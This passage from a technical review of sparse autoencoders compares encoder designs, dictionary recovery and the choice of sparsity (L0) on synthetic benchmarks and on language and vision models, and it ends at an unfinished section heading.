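When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common features.

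TopK learned nearly the whole dictionary with a one-pass encoder, which is surprising because the codes are too dense to recover. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the formula for per-input inference allows only about 8 active features, and these inputs had 20. TopK's result agrees with the uniqueness theorems, under which enough varied data can determine the directions for k up to d/2, or 50 here. A dictionary can therefore be correct even when it can't be used to recover the codes of individual inputs.

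Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than the other designs do. However, the number of active features in their data varies from input to input, which TopK doesn't allow for, so it isn't obvious in advance that the stricter limit would perform better.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The features are more realistic than those in the other experiments because many form hierarchies, in which a narrow feature can be active only if a broader one is, while some exclude each other and others tend to occur together. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, and were trained on 200 million activations.

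MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best but was poor at finding the planted directions and at detecting when features were active. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, MP-SAE explained more of the variance but its feature scores fell.

A rough calculation suggests why. In 256 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random columns removes about 5% of the remainder's squared length, whatever the remainder contains. In 1,536 dimensions, it removes less than 1%. A method that searches for the best column at every step can therefore reduce the error with columns unrelated to the planted features, and can do so more easily in fewer dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise.

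Supervised linear probes, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. A probe with a threshold makes the same kind of calculation as an SAE latent, so one linear map was enough to detect these features well. The SAEs' lower scores therefore came mainly from what they had learned, not from a limit on detecting features in one pass. This may be partly because an SAE with too few latents gets a lower training loss when each latent mixes several features.

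### Whether the encoder or the dictionary limits SAEs

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the simple encoder limits sparse autoencoders, and they recommend more expressive ones. Barin Pacela and colleagues instead conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck and that replacing the encoder doesn't help. David Klindt is an author of both papers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that an expressive encoder can make the features worse.

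The results conflict less than the conclusions. When we sort the experiments by the quality of the dictionary, per-input inference helps in the expected places:

| Dictionary | Features | Effect of replacing the one-pass encoder |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 16 | Highest score of all methods tested |
| TopK decoder, cosine similarity 0.93 | 100 | Code MCC from about 0.4 to 0.87, on the likeliest reading |
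| SAE decoder learned from 1,024 activations | 16 | Little change |
| ReLU and JumpReLU decoders, best penalty | 5,000 | For example, from 0.25 to 0.4, against 0.95 with the true dictionary |

Better inference can't repair a bad dictionary because it only finds the sparsest way to write y in terms of the decoder's columns. If those columns aren't the network's features, the result won't decompose y into them.

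Replacing the encoder after training doesn't fully rule it out as a cause of the failure, however, because the decoder learned its dictionary from the original encoder's latents. FISTA with a learned dictionary reached a code MCC of 0.98 on the same kind of data where ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, both the MLP and sparse coding learned better directions than the SAE. A poor one-pass encoder could therefore be the cause of a poor dictionary.

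MP-SAE shows that better inference doesn't always lead to better directions, and the TopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues shows that good directions don't require it. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that training finds the right dictionary when the wrong ones can't reconstruct the activations just as well. A strict limit on the number of latents raises the reconstruction error of wrong dictionaries, while a flexible search lowers it.

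A practical compromise is to start with an SAE and refine its dictionary. With 100 features, Barin Pacela and colleagues started dictionary learning with FISTA from a trained TopK decoder. The code MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, while a random start began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to get there. Both starts ended at the same score, so the SAE saved time without making the solution worse. With 5,000 features, starting from the SAE no longer gave any advantage.

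### Small sizes, independent features and untuned baselines

The synthetic activations have far fewer dimensions than those of a language model, which makes one-pass reading harder. With random directions and equal strengths, the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d) relative to an active feature:

| Experiment | Active features | Dimensions | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, small run | 3 | 8 | 0.61 |
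| Barin Pacela and colleagues, 100 features | 10 | 47 | 0.46 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 0.45 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large run | 20 | 200 | 0.32 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 34 | 768 | 0.21 |
| Running example, if k = 50 | 50 | 4,096 | 0.11 |
| Running example, if k = 250 | 250 | 4,096 | 0.25 |

If a language model has only a few dozen active features per word, most of these experiments overstate the performance gap caused by using a one-pass encoder. If it has several hundred, their estimates may be about right. Because k is unknown, the experiments can't show how large the gap is in practice.

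Most of these experiments also choose the active features independently. The exceptions are SynthSAEBench and the withheld combinations, which only restrict which features occur with feature 1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations in SynthSAEBench stronger, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected features slightly less well, as one would expect if latents merge features that occur together. They didn't test FISTA with the true dictionary on these data, so nobody has measured how much of the remaining error better inference could remove when features are correlated and hierarchical. All the experiments assume that y = Ax holds exactly or with simple noise.

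The choice of baselines matters at least as much. O'Neill and colleagues used neither TopK nor JumpReLU SAEs, and they say their sparse coding and per-input optimisation were also far from the best available. Barin Pacela and colleagues included newer SAEs but trained them all with the same optimiser settings, and two of the designs ended up with about 90 active latents instead of the correct 10. Their comparison therefore can't show how good those decoders would have been at the right L0.

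## Experiments on the choice of sparsity

Anyone training an SAE has to choose L0 without knowing k, the number of active features. The recovery theorems give the number of active features a decoder could recover, but a network may use fewer or more, so the theorems don't determine k. The L0 that produces the best dictionary is a separate number, which researchers can look for by training SAEs at several L0 values on data with planted features.

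| Planted data | Ceiling for per-input inference | Average k | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong*: 50 perpendicular features, 100 dimensions | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| The same data, SAE with only 25 latents | 50 | 11 | about 7.6 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench: 16,384 features, 768 dimensions, 4,096 latents | about 62 | 34 | about 25 for most designs |
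| Korznikov and colleagues: 3,200 features, 100 dimensions | about 8 | 20 | 20 worked for TopK, the only value reported |

In the first row, recovery would be possible even with all 50 features active, but an L0 of 50 would be far too high for data with 11 active features. In the last row, the ceiling is below k, yet TopK learned the dictionary with L0 set to k. So in the running example, neither the 250 active features that per-input inference allows nor the 26 that the one-pass guarantee covers is a recommended value of L0.

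### Too few latents

*Sparse but Wrong* used 50 features with randomly correlated activity, the most common about seven times as frequent as the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million activations. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were especially bad. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

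When L0 is too low, mixtures of the true directions give a lower reconstruction loss than the true directions themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned mixtures.

Two perpendicular features, a₁ and a₂, show why. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each but may use only one latent per input. If both features are active at strength 1, the latent for a₁ misses a₂, so the squared error is 1. Tilting this latent towards a₂ by an angle θ lowers that error to 1 − sin 2θ but raises the error when only a₁ is active from 0 to sin²θ. For small angles, the decrease is proportional to θ and the increase to θ², so some tilt always lowers the average error. At 10 degrees, the first error falls by 0.34 and the second rises by 0.03. If the two cases are equally common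 and the other latent stays at a₂, the best tilt is about 32 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for perpendicular features and a TopK SAE without offsets, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

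They saw this happen in the small model with five features, of which two were active on average. They correlated one feature's activity with that of the other four, started the SAE at the true dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. With a correlation of 0.4, the other four latents each picked up a positive component of the first feature. With −0.4 they picked up a negative component, and with no correlation there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

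The proof doesn't account for the last two correlation results, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it covers negative correlations. It is based on inputs where one feature's latent fires and another active feature is left out. Both features have positive strengths, so the predicted tilt is always positive. The results probably differ because the proof omits the decoder offset, which can add the average of whatever the SAE leaves out to every reconstruction. Giving a latent a positive component of another feature then helps only if more of that feature than average is missing when the latent fires. If less than average is missing, a negative component helps.

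Negative mixing could be common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

The theorem also applies to TopK when L0 equals the average number of active features, provided that this number varies across inputs. In the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, about 44% of inputs should have more than the average of 20 active features, so the true dictionary isn't a local minimum for the theorem's version of TopK. Their TopK SAE still recovered nearly all the directions. When the true dictionary isn't a local minimum, the learned directions can still be only slightly shifted from the true ones, particularly if features are independent and an offset can absorb most of what is missing. The three other designs failed at the same L0, so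 matching the average isn't enough to ensure recovery.

### Too many latents

When L0 is too high, wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly. Take the same two perpendicular features, but let the SAE use both latents on every input. Tilt the latents *away* from each other by an angle θ below 45 degrees, giving

b₁ = cos θ · a₁ − sin θ · a₂

b₂ = cos θ · a₂ − sin θ · a₁

Then a₁ = (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)/cos 2θ, and likewise for a₂. All the coefficients are positive, so the SAE can reproduce any combination of the features exactly, and a one-pass encoder can compute the latents. A single active feature turns on both latents. Limiting the SAE to one latent when only one feature is active would rule out these dictionaries.

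This suggests that too low an L0 pushes the SAE away from the true dictionary, while too high an L0 mostly removes the pressure to find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a matching asymmetry when they changed L0 during training on the 50-feature data. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and was gradually lowered to 11 learned the correct features. One that started at 2 and moved to 11 ended with many wrong features, even though it spent the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps at the right value. When k is uncertain, starting too high and lowering it is therefore safer.

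### Results on a larger benchmark

For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. They treated each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. As L0 rose, recall (the share of a feature's occurrences that its latent detects) increased, but precision (the share of a latent's activations where the feature is present) fell. They chose an L0 of 25 for further experiments because it seemed to suit most of the SAEs, although 34 features are active on average.

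The SAE's width probably explains much of this difference. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an SAE does best to represent the common features and ignore most of the others. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE with 25 latents had its cleanest dictionary at an L0 near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, though it still mixed in some of the features it had no latents for. In SynthSAEBench, the 4,096 most common features account for roughly half to two-thirds of all activity, or 17 to 23 active features per input, which is not far from 25. This is a rough calculation from the stated frequencies that ignores the hierarchy.

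Poor results at low L0 are partly a training problem. At an L0 of 15, many latents in the BatchTopK and especially the Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired. A better method for reviving these latents improved the Matryoshka SAEs without changing L0, so not all of the decline at low L0 is due to mixing.

The best L0 can also depend on whether the aim is to learn directions or to detect features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven values of L0 each. The decoder still matched the true directions well at high L0, but for most designs the F1 score fell once L0 passed an optimum. An SAE can evidently learn good directions even when its latents fire too often.

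This matters for language models, where researchers often judge L0 by *sparse probing*, which trains a classifier to detect a known concept from a few latents. Chanin notes that the classifier can learn its own threshold for each latent, so sparse probing doesn't penalise latents that fire too often. When classifiers used 16 latents to detect one planted feature, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the quality of the directions but −0.22 with F1. Accuracy was also above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it barely distinguished them. The L0 that scores best on sparse probing may therefore be too high for identifying which features are active.

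### Trade-off curves and very small values

Researchers who introduce a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for the 50-feature data and added an SAE with the true dictionary. Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error than this SAE, so a researcher who relied on the plot would have rejected the true dictionary.

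O'Neill and colleagues trained each method on their 16-feature data with a range of L1 penalties and also plotted the accuracy of the codes. At a given L0, sparse coding had slightly lower reconstruction error than the other methods, except where very small latents inflated its L0. Its code MCC was higher than theirs at every L0. This supports per-input inference at equal sparsity, but it doesn't establish that the best L0 is the same for every method.

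The comparison also depends on the threshold for counting a latent as active. The gradient-based sparse coding used by O'Neill and colleagues rarely makes a latent exactly zero. The gradient of the L1 penalty has the same size however small the latent is, so a latent that should be zero tends to jump back and forth across zero. They therefore drew several curves for sparse coding, each with a different threshold. ISTA avoids these jumps because its shrinkage step sets small values to exactly zero.

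The effect was extreme when they applied a similar method to GPT-2 activations, using a dictionary of 16,896 columns. None of the latents was exactly zero, so L0 was formally 16,896. Ignoring values below 10⁻⁵ reduced it to 18.56. The standard SAE had an L0 of 35.66 with the same penalty weight, so sparse coding was about half as dense as the SAE with the threshold and hundreds of times denser without it.

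Tiny values add little to the sum of the latents' absolute values. The advantage of sparse coding was clearer when O'Neill and colleagues plotted accuracy against this sum. However, the sum also depends on how strong the active features are, so it can't replace L0 as an estimate of k.

### Choosing L0 without knowing k

Since mixing makes latents overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 that minimises the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns. If two latents contain the same extra feature with coefficients γ₁ and γ₂, and all the features are perpendicular, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to γ₁γ₂. On the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 when they reduced the number of dimensions to 40, which forced the features to overlap.

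The method assumes that the true directions overlap little, at least compared with the overlap that mixing adds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect mixing to dominate the random overlaps of superposition, but whether it does depends on how strong the mixing is. With 4,096 dimensions, random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.0125. If every latent contained the same extra feature with a coefficient of 0.1, the average would rise to only about 0.015. Averaging over many pairs makes such a change measurable, but differences in how much related features overlap could hide it. A low average also doesn't prove that the directions are right, since any set of perpendicular directions scores zero.

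On language models, the measure sometimes changes little over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially those that are too low. The measure also requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single training run instead, which worked on planted data but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

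Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use the length of the activation instead. If y = Ax and the columns of A have unit length, then

‖y‖² = the sum of all xᵢ² + the sum over pairs i ≠ j of xᵢxⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

When the directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small and y has about the same length as the code x. Lee and colleagues' top-AFA design keeps the largest latents until their combined length matches that of y, so the number of active latents varies between inputs and the researcher doesn't set k. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the two lengths. They report reconstruction comparable to that of TopK SAEs.

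Their theorem states that ‖x‖² lies between ‖y‖²/(1 + μ(m − 1)) and ‖y‖²/(1 − μ(m − 1)), where μ is the coherence. The upper limit is meaningful only if μ(m − 1) is below 1. But the Welch bound implies that

μ(m − 1) ≥ √((m − d)(m − 1)/d)

and the right-hand side is at least 1 whenever m exceeds d. The theorem therefore gives no upper limit on the strengths under any degree of superposition. It couldn't do so without assuming sparsity, because some non-zero codes then produce an activation of zero.

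The approximation can be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. For random directions and k features of equal strength, the first sum is k and the second has a standard deviation of about k√(2/d), so in 4,096 dimensions the typical error in ‖x‖² is about 2% for any k. Related features cause larger errors. If 100 active features have strength 1 and every pair overlaps by 0.02, ‖y‖² is 298 instead of 100.

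Even an exact length doesn't determine k, because one feature at strength 10 gives the same length as 100 perpendicular features at strength 1. Top-AFA gets the number of active latents from the SAE's readings, so it also depends on a good dictionary and encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the weight of the extra loss term may affect L0, and that top-AFA seems to produce much higher L0 values than researchers usually consider practical.

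BatchTopK also varies the number of active latents, but around a preset average. After training, it uses one threshold for all latents, which may be too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU avoids this by learning a separate threshold for each latent. On the 50-feature data, its L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, so such a plateau might reveal k. This is most plausible when active features are clearly stronger than interference, and a network with many faint features might not produce a plateau.

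Another proposal uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. It assumes that the network's own features give the shortest description. The dog and border collie example gives reason to doubt this, because the wrong dictionary reconstructed the activations equally well with fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method needs SAEs with almost equal reconstruction error, so it can't choose L0 for a fixed width.

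### Whether a weaker encoder needs a sparser code

In the running example, the guarantee for one pass on typical inputs covers about a tenth as many active features as per-input inference can handle. The guarantee limits the number of features active in the network, so it isn't a reason to give a standard SAE a correspondingly lower L0. Every active feature adds interference to the encoder's readings, whether or not the SAE's output includes it. Lowering L0 leaves the readings unchanged and only discards more of them.

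The normal approximation for random directions and equal strengths shows the effect on a TopK encoder that already has the true dictionary:

| Active features | Latents kept | Correct | False detections | Missed features | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 74 | 0.41 |
| 250 | 250 | 155 | 95 | 95 | 0.62 |
| 250 | 195 | 142 | 53 | 108 | 0.64 |
| 250 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 224 | 0.19 |

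With 100 active features, the L0 that maximises F1 is almost exactly k. With 250, interference is severe and the best L0 is about 195, so a weak encoder works better with a somewhat sparser code, though the best L0 is still far above 26. A researcher who cares only about avoiding false detections could reasonably choose a lower L0. Per-input inference with the true dictionary would recover nearly all of the features at this density, so its best L0 would be close to k.

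These figures apply to a dictionary that has already been trained. During training, a low L0 also causes the SAE to mix features, because the missing features are still part of the activation it has to reconstruct. One way to avoid the conflict would be to train near the L0 that suits the dictionary and raise the thresholds afterwards, when using the latents as detectors, but none of these experiments tested this.

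Stopping early can hurt an iterative encoder more. If matching pursuit stops after 26 of 100 features, the encoding doesn't benefit from subtracting the other 74.

The best L0 in SynthSAEBench was below 34, and the narrow dictionary explains this better than the limits of one-pass encoding do. Linear probes detected the common features well, so those limits probably aren't the main reason.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the encoder on the best L0. SynthSAEBench comes closest, since it includes both one-pass SAEs and MP-SAE over the same range of L0. But each SAE learned its own dictionary, and MP-SAE's was poor, so a difference between their best L0 values could come from the dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues varied the sparsity of several encoders on the same data, but they compared accuracy at each L0 and did not look for each encoder's best L0. A direct test would give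 a one-pass encoder and a per-input method the same true dictionary and find the L0 with the best F1 for each. It would then repeat the search with both methods learning the dictionary themselves.

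## Measurements on language and vision models

Because the features of a real language or vision model are unknown, as are m and k, researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the truth. They measure three other things instead:

- reconstruction, meaning how much of the activation the SAE leaves unexplained, or how much worse the model predicts when the reconstruction replaces the activation
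- probing accuracy, meaning how well a classifier can detect a known property of the input from the latents
- interpretability scores, which rate how well a short description of a latent predicts when it fires

An SAE can do well on any of these measurements and still learn the wrong features. On data with planted directions, the SAE that reconstructed best was poor at finding them.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, treat m as undefined in real networks and estimate a number of "effective features" instead. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and take

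F = exp(−the sum over all latents of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F equals the number of latents in use if all have equal shares of the total activation. In small networks with known features, the resulting measure of superposition had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one. But F can't replace m in the recovery formulas, because rare and weak features hardly affect it. If one latent has half of the activation and 1,000 others share the rest equally, F is only about 63. F also can't exceed the width of the SAE.

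### Encoders compared on language models

O'Neill and colleagues made an early comparison on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They trained three methods on 406 million tokens of web text, each with a dictionary of 16,896 columns:

| Method | Normalised squared error | L0 | Latents that never fired | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
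| MLP encoder, one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring tiny values | none | about 0.6 |

The interpretability score was measured on 500 randomly chosen latents from each method. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent based on its ten strongest activations and its effect on the model's output. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent, and the score is the F1 of those predictions.

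The MLP encoder did better than the SAE on both error and interpretability, with fewer active latents. This counters the worry that a more powerful encoder must produce unnatural features. But the interpretability score doesn't measure whether the network uses those features. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, and a test based on the strongest activations can miss that a latent means something else when it is weakly active. O'Neill and colleagues say the MLP's advantage still needs an explanation.

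Their result for sparse coding is weak evidence about per-input inference. They hadn't optimised the method for this scale, and they attribute its lower score to poor training. Sparse coding's reconstruction error was higher than the SAE's, but its L0 was lower, so the two weren't compared at equal sparsity.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* includes a later test on two language models. Barin Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets, such as product reviews and news topics, on three kinds of input: the raw activations, the latents of an SAE, and codes from FISTA with a dictionary it had learned. The average test accuracies over three seeds were:

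| Model | Dictionary columns | Learned sparse coding | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. The results show that sparse coding can run on real activations with a dictionary of this size. But the advantage over raw activations is small, and because the comparison changes both the dictionary and the encoder, it can't show which of them helped.

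High accuracy doesn't require the right features either. Since ŷ = Dz + b, for any vector w

⟨w, ŷ⟩ = ⟨Dᵀw, z⟩ + ⟨w, b⟩

If a linear probe can predict a property from the reconstruction, a linear probe can therefore also predict it from the latents, even if every latent mixes features. For this reason alone, probes on the latents of an SAE that reconstructs well should do about as well as probes on the raw activations.

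The test also doesn't include combinations of features withheld from training, where per-input inference had its clearest advantage on planted data. Barin Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-text benchmark with such combinations, so they tested only on text similar to the training data.

### When more iterations help

Vompa compared a one-pass TopK encoder with IHT-SAE and MP-SAE on two models. The language model was Qwen3-4B, reading simple children's stories, and the vision model was CLIP, looking at photographs of cats and dogs. Every SAE had an L0 budget of 32 and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. The loss columns show how much the model's prediction error rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation:

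| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen, variance explained | Qwen, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 steps | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

On CLIP, IHT and matching pursuit both cut the added loss by roughly half or more, though IHT improved little after eight steps. On Qwen, matching pursuit reduced the added loss by 58%, while four IHT steps made almost no difference and further steps increased it. Matching pursuit with 32 steps takes as much computation as 16 IHT steps, and each IHT step takes about as much as a whole TopK pass.

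Vompa's explanation is that a few features in the language model are far stronger than the rest. Matching pursuit subtracts these first, so they no longer distort the readings of the weaker ones. This fits the theorems on unequal strengths. A few huge values would also explain why all five SAEs account for nearly 99.9% of the variance on Qwen but differ threefold in added loss. However, the evidence for unequal strengths comes from the SAEs' own latents, and matching pursuit tends to produce strengths that fall off steeply.

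In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues also tested their MP-SAE on CLIP and the vision model DINOv2, and report that it was more expressive than existing SAEs. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, and they used the MP-SAE to find structure shared by image and caption activations that otherwise look separate. They take this as evidence that some useful features can't be read out in one linear step.

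MP-SAE also lets a researcher change the number of latents after training. If r is the remainder and a is the unit-length column chosen next, subtracting ⟨a, r⟩a changes the squared length of the remainder to

‖r‖² − ⟨a, r⟩²

Each step can therefore only lower the error, whereas TopK SAEs often get worse when researchers change L0 after training. But the formula holds for every dictionary, even a random one, so steadily falling error is no evidence that the dictionary's columns are features.

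Each encoder in these comparisons had its own learned decoder. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith isolated the encoder's effect by freezing trained decoders and changing only the inference method. For a standard SAE on Pythia-70M with 64 active latents, orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the error's length from 34% to 27% of the activation's length, but it was about 11,000 times slower on the same GPU.

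In Mendoza-Smith's SAE with the sparsest decoder, choosing all 64 latents at once gave a relative error of 0.570. Refitting their strengths reduced it to 0.546, and choosing the latents one at a time instead reduced it to 0.458. So about a fifth of the total improvement came from better strengths and most of the rest from choosing better latents.

Iterative hard thresholding also performed worse than orthogonal matching pursuit on these decoders, although it usually does well on idealised compressed sensing problems. Mendoza-Smith suggests that it performs worse when activations aren't exactly k-sparse in the learned dictionary. That could also partly explain Vompa's result on Qwen.

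### Overlap between learned directions

The recovery guarantees require dictionary columns that don't overlap too much, and trained SAEs often break this requirement. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work which found that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite columns. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction that the network uses with both signs. Such a pair makes the coherence close to 1, so the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature.

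An average can hide such pairs. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) defines the *mean self-coherence* as the average squared inner product between different columns. For 16,896 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the GPT-2 dictionaries, this average is about 0.0013. A thousand pairs of opposite columns would raise it by only about 0.5%, even though a single pair voids the coherence guarantee.

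Nelson and colleagues replace the restricted isometry property with a condition that researchers can check on data. Their *approximate* version requires D to nearly preserve lengths only for codes whose non-zero entries lie within the union of two supports that the SAE uses. Checking one pair of inputs involves at most 2k columns, so researchers can sample many pairs instead of checking every possible set of columns.

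Two opposite columns violate even this weaker condition if they are active on different inputs, because the union of those inputs' supports contains both. Nelson and colleagues therefore allow negative latents and keep the k values with the largest magnitude, so that one column can represent both signs. They report that the dictionaries learned by their modified SAEs satisfy the approximate condition, and that reconstruction and agreement between training runs improved. This is the most direct evidence that a trained dictionary can meet a version of the theorems' requirements, but it applies only to the supports the SAE's own encoder produces.

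According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high coherence is probably unavoidable among a language model's own features because they are correlated. Borobia and colleagues' measurements also suggest this, since the decoders they examined had more interference than random matrices. The review describes a workaround in which the language model is fine-tuned together with an SAE whose decoder columns must be nearly perpendicular. If this works, the resulting guarantee applies to the fine-tuned model, whose features may differ from those of the original.

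Large overlaps do less harm between features that are rarely active together, which the standard coherence bound does not take into account. Costa and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent broad and narrow concepts, such as "animal" and "dog", in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. An input is less likely to involve two alternatives than a concept and its category, so this arrangement would place much of the overlap where it causes little interference.

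### Dependent inputs and curved families of features

Theorems about learning a dictionary usually assume that the activations are independent samples. Mencattini and colleagues tested this in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* using DINOv2, which divides an image into a grid of patches and produces an activation for each. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. Nearby patches also had more similar activations than distant ones throughout the network.

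A standard SAE can't use the spatial arrangement of an image's patches, because rearranging them leaves its training loss unchanged. Mencattini and colleagues added a loss term that encourages neighbouring patches to share latents. On DINOv2, this made the latents match visual concepts and whole regions better, but reconstruction of fine detail got worse.

Dependence between patches affects learning the dictionary, because a hundred patches of the same lawn provide less variety than a hundred unrelated patches. The number of activations in a training set therefore overstates how much evidence it contains about the dictionary's directions. When the dictionary is already known, this dependence doesn't change how many active features a decoder can recover from a single activation.

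A more basic problem is that some properties don't have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations of Llama 3.1 8B for text that varied in one respect, such as day of the week, year, temperature or colour. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" group towards the centre of the "Thursday" group changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses this structure.

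For such a family, m and k depend on how we describe it. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a plane. Two coordinates that can be positive or negative describe every day, so we could count two features, usually both active. We could also give each day its own direction and count seven features, with one active at a time. Both descriptions produce the same activations, so we can't use reconstruction to choose which count to put in a recovery formula.

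Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. For the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, they measured the smallest number of latents that could reconstruct each curve. This number was well above the dimension of the space containing the curve. Latents typically responded to a limited range of values, and several of these ranges overlapped. For calendar years, some latents tracked the decade and others the last digit.

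These SAEs therefore used more latents than a compact description needs, so their L0 can overstate the number of separate properties in an activation. A recovery theorem could still apply to the individual latents, but recovering one would give only part of the information about the year.

### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

Exact recovery theorems assume that y = Ax holds with k active features. The reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how far learned dictionaries are from this:

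| Model | SAE | L0 | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | ReLU | 36 | 6% |
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 64 | about 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | TopK | 64 | about 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 12 | TopK | 64 | about 25% |
| CLIP | TopK | 32 | 30% |
| CLIP | MP-SAE | 32 | 24% |

The studies normalise the error differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama come from Mendoza-Smith's SAEs, which were trained on only 200,000 tokens, so longer training would probably lower these figures. The table omits Vompa's figure of 0.1% for Qwen3-4B because a few very large values probably account for most of the variance there.

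If the unexplained part were random noise, it would lower the limits only moderately. In the running example, the classical condition for thresholding allows 37 equally strong features when noise is negligible, and 28 when noise makes up 24% of the squared length.

The part of an activation that an SAE leaves unexplained may contain features that the SAE has no latents for, features it missed because its L0 was too low, or curved structure that the latents only approximate. The error then depends on which features are active, so theorems that assume the noise is independent of them don't apply. When Mendoza-Smith replaced the encoder of an SAE on Pythia-70M and kept the same decoder and L0, the squared error fell from about 12% to 7%, so some of the original error came from the encoder's inference and wasn't a property of the activations.

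### Different features from different seeds

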